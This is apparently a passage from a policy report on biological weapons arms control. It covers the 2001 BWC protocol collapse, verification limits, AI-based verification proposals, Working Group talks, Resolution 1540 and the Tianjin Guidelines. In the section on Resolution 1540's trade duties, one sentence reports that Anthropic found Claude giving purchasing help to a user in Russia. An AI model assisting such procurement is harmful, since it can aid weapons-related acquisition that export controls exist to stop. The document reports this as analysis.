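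These countries slowed the talks but did not walk out. By the third week they were discussing Tóth's proposals in informal meetings, and Iran said it could work on his text if the rolling text remained as a "safety net". China tried to have the session's report describe the rolling text as the only basis for negotiation, then accepted "underlying basis". By then about forty countries had supported Tóth's text. China wanted a binding protocol in 2001, as it does now, but one that would make it harder to start inspections and maintain Western export controls.

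### Washington's reasons

The United States said almost nothing during the April and May session. Donald Mahley, the ambassador who led the American delegation, was directing a policy review for the new Bush administration. A State Department official later said the review had found 37 problems with the draft.

Mahley announced the result in Geneva on 25 July, saying that the United States could not support the text "even with changes" because the whole approach was wrong. His main argument was that the protocol would detect very little (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). Plants that make the precursors of chemical weapons are few and recognisable, so the CWC can require states to declare them and can treat an undeclared one as suspicious. In biology, almost any facility of reasonable size could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant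 sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list was always changing. States would therefore declare a nearly arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of these, mostly in countries that were unlikely to be cheating. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful or complete information.

Mahley also argued that the protocol would endanger biodefence. The United States had the most to lose because it had the largest declared programme. Full declarations would expose sensitive work, but exemptions to protect it would also let a violator hide a weapons effort in a facility it did not have to declare.

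The third danger was to business. Mahley said that in biotechnology, a competitor can learn something valuable even from a plant's capacity or the arrangement of its equipment. A company could protect itself by restricting what visitors saw, but then it might look guilty, and a hostile government or a rival could exploit that.

Mahley also complained that parts of the text would make it hard to win ratification in the Senate, and that some delegations wanted definitions that would narrow the treaty's ban, or limits on the investigation of outbreaks. Others were still demanding that week that states dissolve their separate export control groups once the protocol took effect, which he said the United States would never accept.

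### The reply from Pearson, Dando and Sims

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), three British academics who had followed the talks closely, answered the speech almost line by line in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. They argued that Mahley had compared the protocol with a system that could reliably catch cheats, when he should have compared it with the BWC as it stood, which had no mandatory declarations, visits or investigators. They also pointed out that Mahley himself had called in 1994 for mandatory measures, including visits to facilities. Rosenberg found an even more awkward statement from September 2000, when Mahley told Congress that the United States had never expected a protocol to make the BWC verifiable by American standards, and that it wanted greater openness to make cheating harder.

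The academics denied that the choice of facilities was arbitrary. Negotiators had picked the most relevant kinds, and trial surveys suggested that a typical European country would declare only tens of sites. Canada expected 30 to 50, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. The academics also compared the rate of visits with the CWC's. If states declared 2,500 facilities worldwide, inspectors could make random visits to at most 3.6 per cent of them each year. For 2000, the OPCW planned to inspect 8 per cent of plants making Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 0.1 per cent of those making unlisted organic chemicals.

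That comparison also supports Mahley's argument. At 3.6 per cent a year, the average facility would wait about 28 years for a random visit. But the wait would vary widely between countries, because every declaring state was due at least two visits in five years. A country with five declared facilities could expect inspectors at one of them every two or three years, while the United States, with far more facilities, could receive at most seven visits a year.

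The rebuttal is strongest on business secrets. The Food and Drug Administration already made about 22,000 inspections a year, so seven more visits, in which the host controlled access, would have added little burden. Other countries had carried out at least eleven practice visits, two of them at biodefence facilities, and reported little risk to confidential information. Mahley had testified in 2000 that the United States had lost no commercial or military secrets through CWC inspections, and that he was confident of protecting biological sites equally well.

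Pearson and colleagues replied that other states with biodefence programmes were content with the text, and that the United States had asked for the exemptions Mahley criticised. Rosenberg made the same point about several other weaknesses. American negotiators had opposed sampling during visits and had insisted that the host control access. They had also changed the purpose of transparency visits from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence that they were consistent. This shows that Washington's position was inconsistent, but the protocol still had large loopholes.

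The academics are least convincing on deterrence. They say that a government planning to build biological weapons would probably not join the protocol, since it could not be sure of escaping exposure. If so, visits would mostly have gone to states with nothing to hide, as Mahley said. Rosenberg gives a better argument, which comes from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A government that wants biological weapons would want to hide the work inside a legitimate factory, where the equipment and purchases look normal. If inspectors might visit that factory, the government has to move the work to a secret site, which costs more and would reveal a violation if anyone found it. The protocol would then have helped intelligence agencies by leaving them fewer innocent explanations to rule out, even if no visit ever caught anyone. No one can say how often it would have helped in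 this way.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward argues that the American decision only hastened a failure that the 1994 mandate had made inevitable. Russia was still dissatisfied with the definitions, and Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. Iran said there would be no protocol until states had settled the question of transfers. Since the group worked by consensus, Western governments would have had to accept these demands or give up on the protocol.

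Tóth said in May that positions on transfers were still "very far apart", and the demand Mahley quoted, to dissolve export control groups, came in the final session. These disputes would have had to be settled in four weeks, which makes it hard to describe the treaty as nearly finished.

Ward also says that Tóth's text was dead on arrival, but reports from the time contradict this. Rissanen wrote that by the end of the May session the text had become the working basis of the talks in practice, and Tóth had reduced the main disputes to six areas. Pearson and colleagues counted that when delegates returned in July, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the text as the basis for a final agreement. If that count is right, most of the seven countries behind the paper of 4 May must have changed their position. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S.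 Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, cites an official close to the talks who said that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Supporting a text as a basis for agreement is easier than accepting its terms, but such broad support would be unlikely if the text were already dead.

Ward concedes that chairmen's texts had broken similar deadlocks over the CWC and the nuclear test ban treaty, after late concessions to China and others, but he thinks the dissatisfaction was greater this time. That is hard to judge, because the other governments were bargaining while they waited for the United States to make its position clear. Press reports had predicted an American rejection since April. Iran said openly that it would not make concessions only to see the effort undermined at the last stage, and Rosenberg thought American silence let the text's other critics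 avoid committing themselves. The hard positions these governments took in the spring are therefore weak evidence of what they would have accepted if the United States had wanted a deal.

It is also uncertain whether another American administration would have wanted a protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that his administration would have embraced the protocol.

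Most likely, Tóth had a nearly complete draft but no agreement on its hardest parts, and the United States withdrew before anyone could find out whether China, Russia and Iran would compromise. Ward is right that they might have refused, but he has not shown that they would have. The United States bears most of the responsibility for ending the talks because it ruled out the text "even with changes".

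The other states could in theory have gone on without the United States. Under Tóth's text, the protocol would have taken effect once 65 states from a spread of regions had ratified it. China had wanted to require ratification by more than half of the BWC's members and by all three of its depositaries, Britain, Russia and the United States, which would have given the United States a veto. But most delegations did not want to continue without the Americans. They spent the remaining weeks on a report of their work, but failed to agree on it because they could not decide whether it should blame the United States.

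At the review conference in November 2001, China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable" and asked for negotiations to resume. Rissanen (2001), in *Calm After the Storm*, noticed that the countries most eager to restart the talks included several that had resisted Tóth's text six months earlier. They risked little by showing enthusiasm, since Washington had already rejected the protocol. Two days after the general debate ended, the American delegation said it would not support the Ad Hoc Group in any form. The group never met again, although nobody cancelled its mandate, and BWC members did not agree to new talks that included verification until 2022.

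## Can compliance with the biological weapons ban be verified today?

Nobody can currently show that a state has no biological weapons programme. Analysts can sometimes find signs that a state's account of its own work is incomplete, but governments disagree about how useful these signs are.

### Why biology is harder to check

Counting material is less useful for verifying the ban on biological weapons than for checking nuclear or chemical weapons, because biological agents reproduce. A laboratory could destroy nearly all its samples before an inspection and regrow them afterwards, so even with an exact count of its freezer contents, inspectors would know little about what it might have a month later. Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which come from large, recognisable plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium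 as roughly enough for one bomb, so a gap of that size in a country's accounts is a reason for alarm. Inspectors can also measure chemical weapons, because an army needs tonnes of them.

Equipment is also weak evidence, because the same machines and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which is being made (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). An early-stage weapons programme may need only a few rooms in an institute that does other work. Staff can also clean a laboratory quickly, according to *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* in Georgetown Security Studies Review.

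Defensive research also makes verification harder. Scientists who test an anthrax vaccine have to keep anthrax and expose animals to it, and people developing a weapon might do similar experiments. The two become easier to tell apart later, if a programme makes far more of the agent than any test could need or puts it into munitions. Inspectors arriving then might recognise a violation, but a government can delay those steps until shortly before it wants the weapon.

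The CWC's negotiators had an easier starting point because some states had declared stockpiles or were known to have them, and inspectors could watch their destruction. The BWC also required states to destroy their weapons, within nine months, but its negotiators devised no way to oversee this, according to The Trench, a disarmament blog. The main task now is to stop states from arming in future, when there may be no stockpile to find.

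The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls the traditional combination of pathogen lists and facility inspections increasingly inadequate. Fluegel reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible. They are probably right if verification means certainty that nobody is cheating. Some of the newer methods could help with the more modest aim of making cheating riskier and more expensive.

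### What newer methods can show

Genetic sequencing can identify an organism, compare it with known strains and sometimes reveal genetic engineering. It is most useful after an outbreak or an attack. When someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, investigators used rare mutations to link the spores to a flask at a US Army laboratory. A National Academies committee later concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

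Sequencing also cannot establish on its own whether a pathogen was meant as a weapon, because natural strains can be used as weapons and ordinary research can involve engineered ones. The bacterium that caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak escaped from a weapons facility, but when Jason Sahl and colleagues published its genome from victims' preserved tissue in 2016, they reported no sign of genetic engineering. Sequencing may also help clear a falsely accused state by showing that an outbreak matches strains already circulating nearby, but only if investigators can get a sample.

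Open-source monitoring needs no access to laboratories. Analysts search scientific papers, patents, budgets, purchasing notices and satellite images for inconsistencies. One example, from Georgetown Security Studies Review, is an active laboratory that suddenly publishes much less. AI can help by translating documents, comparing them across years and flagging changes for a person to examine. But a drop in publications may only mean that the laboratory lost a grant or that its staff are working on something a company wants to patent. Such findings can justify questioning a government, but they do not prove a violation. A government that expects to be watched can also plant false information.

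The available data are also uneven. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites official figures for 2025 showing that 113 members submitted the BWC's voluntary yearly reports and 74 of them restricted access. The public could read reports from the other 39, about a fifth of the membership. Member states can read the restricted reports too, so a system they ran together could use more data, but it would still have no reports from the 76 members that submitted nothing. A system that relied on public data would put the most scrutiny on the most open countries, giving them a reason to publish less.

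AI developers would also find it hard to train such a system, because few biological weapons programmes have been confirmed and much of the evidence about them is decades old.

### How false alarms add up

Even an accurate AI system could flag far more lawful laboratories than violators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 laboratories do work relevant to the treaty and 10 of them secretly serve weapons programmes. Every year the system reviews them all, flags nine of the ten violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful laboratories. It would produce nine correct flags and about 100 false ones, so a flagged laboratory would have only an 8 per cent chance of being a violator.

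| False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged laboratory is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | About 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

These figures assume that violators are easy to spot. If they hid well enough for the system to catch only three of the ten, a 1 per cent false alarm rate would bring the chance that an alarm is correct down to about 3 per cent. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the system would usually miss more violators.

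A second check would help greatly if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Applying another test with the same error rates to only the flagged laboratories would leave about eight violators and one lawful laboratory flagged. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap. A lawful military vaccine laboratory that publishes little and buys unusual equipment could look suspicious to both an algorithm and a human analyst.

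The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. States might be able to handle a hundred informal questions a year, but they could not handle a hundred formal accusations, given that they had used the consultation procedure in Article V only twice by 2022. Georgetown Security Studies Review therefore suggests that any flag should come with an explanation and a period for a written reply, with Article V as the last resort. It proposes a voluntary one-year trial using public information and the reports states already submit. The trial would be a reasonable way to learn whether AI makes the reports more complete and easier to compare, but it could not establish whether AI finds secret weapons programmes, because nobody would know how many the system had missed.

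### Accusations between the United States, Russia and China

Governments accuse one another of violations. The US State Department has said in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. It has also raised concerns about Chinese research with possible weapons applications, and has said it cannot confirm that China eliminated an older programme. Russia and China deny violating the treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has always met all its obligations, citing its biosecurity laws and the reports it has submitted every year since 1989.

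China and Russia voice similar suspicions about the United States. In September 2021 the Chinese disarmament ambassador, Li Song, urged Washington to meet its obligations transparently and support new talks on a verification protocol, according to China Daily's *US urged to obey weapons convention* (2021). A month later China and Russia issued their first joint statement on the BWC. According to China Daily, they complained that the United States and its allies gave no "meaningful information" about certain military biological activities, and they called for openness about work at home and overseas. In 2022 Russia made a formal complaint about laboratories in Ukraine, and the United States and Ukraine rejected it.

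The origin of COVID-19 has become part of the same dispute, with American and Chinese officials each suggesting that the virus might be connected with the other country's research. Scientists had largely rejected these accusations and both governments denied them, according to a South China Morning Post report reposted by mtqnews (2021).

Both sides of the verification debate use the accusations to support their positions. China cites American secrecy as a reason for a binding protocol. In a working paper for the current talks, it argued that a verification mechanism would be the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust. In 2001, American officials used suspicion of cheating to argue against a protocol, saying that inspectors would miss a determined violator and burden honest states. Neither argument depends on proving any particular accusation, which may be one reason the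 accusations persist.

Inspections might not end these disputes, since years of published information about the Ukrainian laboratories did not change Russia's position. But a neutral finding could matter to governments that had not taken sides, as the OPCW's findings on Syria have mattered.

The accusations make it harder for states to agree. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, reports that the 2022 review conference could not complete its article-by-article review of the BWC because states disagreed about how to describe recent allegations. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing members to consider its proposal that states report on their military laboratories overseas.

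### Trump's AI verification proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to make countries comply with the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not specify what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it flagged a country. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

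Within two days, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the initiative "brilliant" and said Russia was ready to take part, but that it would be better to document it internationally (TASS, *US President Trump's initiative to halt bioweapons development 'is brilliant'*). There was no text to accept or reject, so the praise committed Russia to very little.

China's main statement on the subject that autumn came in October, when its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a General Assembly committee that China welcomed "concrete proposals from all sides" on a verification mechanism (Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). Shen did not mention Trump's plan. China again called for a legally binding protocol in its November policy paper.

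Specialists were interested but doubtful. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, delivered to the same committee, Lentzos (2025) described the new attention to verification, including AI-based methods, as both an opportunity and a responsibility. In *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events (2025) asked whether a shared system might leak secrets from its training data, and whether states would trust it if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. Fluegel found experts divided over how useful AI would be, though none expected it to solve the verification problem alone. He thought they should treat the speech mainly as a political opening, because an American president was showing interest in a treaty that Washington had long been reluctant to strengthen. The United States could, for example, offer poorer countries AI tools for preparing their yearly reports.

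The United States submitted no working paper on the plan to the December 2025 talks and instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace attacks, and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped a question about how to stop people losing confidence in AI-assisted verification. Many of DiNanno's suggestions could help national authorities, but they would not amount to a system for judging whether states comply. CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August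 2026 sessions record no American proposal to develop one.

### The Working Group's negotiations

The 2022 review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention and gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, national laws, and cooperation on peaceful uses. The group decides by consensus, as the Ad Hoc Group did. The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who became chair late in the process, has tried to get it to agree on a single report.

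A successful report would recommend that the next review conference set up another open-ended working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would still not create inspections. Members broadly agree on this step but have argued about what the new group should be allowed to consider.

One dispute is over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which negotiators chose in 2022 to leave open whether the measures would be binding. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a familiar disagreement in February, when some delegations insisted that only binding verification could be effective and others thought voluntary measures could support a binding core. When talks resumed in August, the United States raised questions about the "legally-binding" wording.

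States also disagreed about which promises to verify. In February the United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on transfers, and others wanted verification to cover the promise in Article X to share biology for peaceful purposes. By the last day of the August session, a compromise based on the wording of Article I had settled almost all the disputed sub-paragraphs on verification.

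The draft as a whole had also advanced. CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed about 75 per cent of the text by the end of the February session. By the end of August the figure was 93.5 per cent, including passages accepted only in informal meetings. All of this agreement is provisional, and states have no obligation to keep to the parts they accepted if the full report fails. The percentage is also based on word count, regardless of difficulty, and the unresolved passages included some of the oldest disputes, such as those over sanctions and the role of consensus in future bodies.

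CBW Events identified Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. In February Russia described the negotiations as only a "first reading", a description Meyer firmly rejected. Russia also wanted to keep help for victims of a biological attack separate from peaceful cooperation, and objected to letting observers address meetings. Iran wanted weaker wording in places, and submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. A week before the August session, Russian and Iranian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums and specifically mentioned the BWC.

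These two countries were not the only obstacle. In August the United States was the only country in plenary to oppose letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the EU, contribute to a cooperation fund. It was also the only one to withhold agreement on wording about geographical and gender balance among scientific experts. Several delegations reopened passages they had already accepted informally. Meyer asked why countries sent diplomats to informal consultations if they could not accept the same words in the formal meeting.

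Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement in December the process risked "imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether another forum would be more useful. CBW Events suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X to argue over. The Protocol bans only the use of these weapons, so work under it could strengthen investigations of alleged attacks but would do less about secret development and stockpiling.

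The outcome was still open when the Working Group began its final scheduled session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could act without delay. The annual meeting of member states, scheduled for 14–16 December, was due to set the conference's dates. If the conference creates the new group on verification, the group's members will still have to decide what to verify and whether the measures should be binding. Any treaty they negotiate would then need ratification, so binding inspections are unlikely before the 2030s.

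## Resolution 1540 and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

Binding inspections under the BWC may be years away, but governments already have two instruments aimed at the people who might make a weapon. Resolution 1540 obliges every state to control what people and companies do on its territory. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are ten voluntary principles for scientists and their institutions.

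### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to make decisions that bind all UN members. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that this was quicker than negotiating a treaty, and that the resolution does not authorise the use of force. No state had to ratify the resolution, so it also binds governments that have stayed out of one or both conventions, such as Israel, Egypt and North Korea.

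*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) first bans states from giving any form of support to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must cover anyone who attempts, assists or finances these acts, or takes part in them as an accomplice. The resolution is more specific about what a criminal code should contain than Article IV of the BWC, which requires states to prevent much of this but lets them choose how.

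The remaining duties concern materials and trade. Each state must account for dangerous items, secure them during production, use, storage and transport, and police its borders against smuggling and illegal brokering. It must also control exports, including goods that only pass through its territory, and the financing and transport that support a sale. These rules address the kind of purchasing help that Anthropic found Claude giving a user in Russia.

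The resolution qualifies most of these duties with the words "appropriate effective" but gives no test for either word. A government with one short law can therefore claim to comply, and other governments have no agreed standard for showing that it does not.

### Reports, assistance and the absence of penalties

A committee of the Security Council's fifteen current members oversees the resolution, with help from up to nine experts. The resolution called on states to report to the committee within six months on what they had done or planned to do to implement it, and the Council has since encouraged them to send further information whenever they can.

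The Government of China's *Report of China on implementation of United Nations Security Council resolution 1540* (2004) is typical of what the committee receives. It goes through the resolution clause by clause and lists eight main laws and sets of regulations, most of which include lists of controlled goods. It also describes Hong Kong's separate laws, which allow life imprisonment for biological weapons offences. Such reports are useful for finding gaps in the law, but they give little idea of how well customs officers or police enforce the law.

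The experts use such reports to fill in a table, known as a matrix, for each country. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, an X means that the committee thinks the state has taken the required steps or has cited a legal basis for them. An X does not necessarily mean that the state has fully met the obligation. A question mark means that the laws cited may be incomplete or irrelevant.

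A state that lacks lawyers, equipment or trained officials can ask for assistance. The committee passes the request to governments and organisations that might help, but they don't have to help. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes one example, a workshop that Germany paid for in Costa Rica in April 2026, where more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on a national plan.

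Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for states with weak laws. The United Nations describes the 1540 Committee as cooperative and states that it is not a sanctions committee and does not investigate or prosecute violations. The resolution's only provision for enforcement is the Security Council's stated intention to monitor progress and take any further decisions that may be required. Punishing a state would require a new Council decision, which any permanent member could veto.

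This design partly reflects some governments' worry during the 2004 debates that the Council might turn coercive measures against states as well as terrorists. Penalties would also fall hardest on poor countries with few officials, and would give them a reason to hide gaps they might otherwise ask for help with. But without penalties, a government that is able but unwilling to fix its laws loses very little by waiting.

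### How far states comply

The published figures mostly measure participation.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| States that have sent a first report | 185 of 193 |
| States that had sent additional information by January 2023 | 124 |
| States with a national contact point, March 2026 | 157 |
| Expert posts filled, March 2026 | 6 of 9 |
| Outreach events the committee joined in 2025 | 26 |

The figures for March 2026 come from Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. By January 2023, 185 states had already submitted first reports, so none of the eight missing states appears to have reported in the three years since. Reports can also become outdated. Liberia last sent one in 2013, and UN staff were discussing an update with its officials in April 2026.

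Nearly every state has sent a report, but far fewer may have the laws the resolution requires. Only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had passed national export control legislation by March 2026, according to UNODA. This figure covers only one region and one requirement, but it measures compliance more clearly than the number of reports does. Gaps in these laws also matter for AI misuse, because someone who has used a model to plan a weapon could look for a supplier in a country with weak controls.

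The committee has had trouble managing its own work. Its members failed to agree on a programme for 2025 after six drafts. Laura Navalta, the disarmament expert at Britain's UN mission, told UNODA that the 2026 programme needed only one draft because it deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. The committee still had no chair when its annual briefing to the Council was due in March, so the United States gave it as that month's Council president.

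Russia and the United States also disagree about how closely the committee should oversee its experts. Any committee member can block the experts' proposals by objecting. The United States wants less of this oversight, while Russia wants the experts to act under the committee's strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

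By December 2027, the committee must complete a full review of how states carry out the resolution. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026) calls the review an opportunity to make clear recommendations for strengthening the resolution. The review should also give a better picture of compliance, since the experts are updating every country's matrix.

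### Could "related materials" include an AI model?

Resolution 1540's duties to secure items and control exports apply to weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". A footnote defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. They must also be covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or be on a national control list.

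A biological design tool that could help design a toxin fits the first half of the definition fairly well, because the footnote mentions both technology and design. The BWC's transfer ban mentions neither. The second half is harder to satisfy. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the non-proliferation researcher Hyuk Kim explains that AI alone is generally not a controlled item. It is usually controlled because of its connection to something already on a list. For example, software that diagnoses faults in equipment for producing controlled materials might qualify, even if its methods are common in civilian industry.

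The BWC could count as the relevant treaty on the disputed broad reading of its bans, but probably not for a general-purpose model.

Any government could avoid the argument by putting certain models on its own control list. The resolution would then oblige it to control their export and to secure them, which might mean protecting their parameters from theft. But the committee does not require any particular list, so one country could have these duties while another, whose companies have equally dangerous models, does not. Listing an open-weight model after its release would also achieve little, because people abroad could already have copies.

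Writing a useful entry for such a list would be difficult. Kim cites a 2020 American rule on software for analysing satellite and other geographic images. One of its criteria was the use of a deep convolutional neural network, a standard technique for recognising objects in pictures. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that the technique was widely used and that the criterion did little to identify sensitive software.

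Kim also doubts that officials can rely on what a buyer says a model is for, because the buyer can train a civilian model further on a small amount of new data and put it to military use. Researchers have done something similar with a surveillance model, adapting it from daytime to infrared images without the original dataset. A buyer can also receive software from abroad by email, or develop a model on a foreign cloud service without importing any hardware.

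Officials would therefore have to rely more on who the buyer is. Kim warns that this could move the resolution's focus from non-state actors to states, because governments agree about prominent terrorist groups but not about each other's companies and laboratories. Refusing a buyer might then look like a judgement on the buyer's country.

The criminal law clause fits AI misuse better because it does not depend on the definition of related materials. If someone uses a chatbot to develop a biological weapon, a law that follows the resolution should cover both the attempt and anyone who assists. A company counts as a non-state actor under the resolution, so it could be liable for assisting, though probably only if it knew what the user was doing. The clause gives governments a firm basis for punishing users and knowing helpers, but a much weaker basis for requiring developers to test or restrict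 their models.

Beatrice Nicolini is more pessimistic, arguing in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution does not account for intangible, dual-use AI technologies. That is a fair description of how the resolution works now, but its wording leaves some room to cover them, since "technology" can include software and states can extend their own control lists.

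Most of the detailed discussion of AI has taken place outside the committee. In September 2025, the University of Warwick and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) started the 1540 TechHorizon project, which brings together AI researchers, export control specialists and officials. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* says the project's purpose is to support the resolution through research and advice. At a symposium in June 2026, participants discussed AI, technology that crosses borders without a physical shipment, and services that customers can rent. The fourth issue of *1540 Compass*, a journal from the UN crime and justice research institute UNICRI, was also about new technologies.

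The UN disarmament office has a more practical proposal, an AI tool to help national authorities recognise controlled goods and spot suspicious trade. It presented the idea to possible donors in November 2025 and was still looking for partners and funding in June 2026. The tool could be valuable in countries with few trained customs officers, but it would not settle whether existing controls apply to AI models.

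### China's statement to the Security Council

According to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026), China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned during the Council's discussion of the committee on 16 March 2026 that people could misuse AI, gene editing and synthetic biology for proliferation. He also called for global frameworks to govern these technologies, praised the committee's work and urged states to strengthen their laws and institutions. Xinhua's report does not explain what the frameworks would require or whether the committee would have a part in them.

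Fu also opposed the abuse of export controls and unilateral sanctions in the name of national security or non-proliferation. China took a similar position in the 2001 protocol talks, when it accepted national export laws but objected to Western controls outside the protocol. Fu's position is consistent with supporting Resolution 1540, which requires export controls, but it makes the resolution harder to apply to AI. If governments have to judge AI exports mainly by the buyer, China is likely to see some refusals as the abuse Fu described, while the exporting government would probably say it was carrying out the resolution.

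### How the Tianjin Guidelines came about

BWC members agreed in 2006 that codes of conduct help make scientists aware of the treaty, and they encouraged one another to support such codes. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a model code for biologists, drafted by experts at Tianjin University, and they submitted a follow-up paper in 2018. In June 2018 the university held a workshop in Tianjin with China's Foreign Ministry and the BWC's support unit. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the BWC's annual meetings, suggested the name of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines during the workshop, according to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (2021), by Wang, Song and Zhang of Tianjin University.

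In January 2021, Tianjin University began working on the proposal with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), the network of science academies. They turned the model code into a set of principles that institutions could adapt or add to their existing codes. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries commented at online workshops in April and May. According to IAP's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, its coordinator, Peter McGrath, played a key role in drafting and editing the text, and the work involved close contact with both the US State Department and China's Foreign Ministry. IAP endorsed the guidelines on 7 July on behalf of more than 140 academies.

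The ten principles cover:

1. ethical standards
2. laws and norms
3. responsible conduct of research
4. respect for research participants
5. management of the research process
6. education and training
7. dissemination of findings
8. public engagement
9. the role of institutions
10. international cooperation

Under the Tianjin guidelines, scientists should consider possible misuse at every stage of their work and weigh benefits against harms when they publish. Institutions should set up ways to monitor and reduce the risks. This advice isn't specific to AI, but a biologist who designs a virus with an AI tool has the same reasons to think about misuse as one who works without it.

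Codes of this kind can only influence people who belong to a scientific institution or care about its standards. They might lead a researcher to question a colleague's project, which could help against threats from inside a laboratory. The anthrax letters of 2001 raised the possibility of such threats. A code would have little effect on a lone attacker with a chatbot or on a secret state programme whose managers had approved the work.

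In September 2021 China and Pakistan asked the next BWC review conference to endorse the guidelines. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021) also proposed that members share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report to the following conference. That month the US State Department told Arms Control Today that IAP's endorsement was "an excellent first step", according to Bugos's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (2021). The department did not comment on China's decision to present the guidelines to BWC members.

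### Evidence of uptake

IAP published the guidelines in six languages and encouraged its member academies to build them into national and institutional codes. This made the text easier to find and gave it scientific backing, but it is not evidence that laboratories adopted the guidelines. IAP's announcement and the paper by Wang and colleagues date from 2021, too early to report any change in how scientists behave.

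To measure the effect of the Tianjin guidelines, a researcher would need to know which institutions changed their rules because of them, and whether staff there then raised more concerns, altered more risky projects or withheld more dangerous details than before. Counting institutions with a code would not be enough, because some codes predate the guidelines. Wang and colleagues list earlier ones from the Netherlands (2007), Japan (2013), Malaysia (2017) and Australia (2018). Without a before-and-after comparison, the guidelines are best regarded as an agreed statement of good practice whose effect on behaviour is unproven.

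### The dispute over one sentence

By August 2026, the draft report of the BWC's Working Group contained a sentence acknowledging the guidelines. On 17 August, the first day of the session, the United States proposed deleting it. *WG9*, a CBW Events report (Guthrie, 2026), records that Iran wanted the group to "take note" of the guidelines instead. Russia indicated that it disagreed with the American position. China said that earlier wording had used "endorse" and that it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

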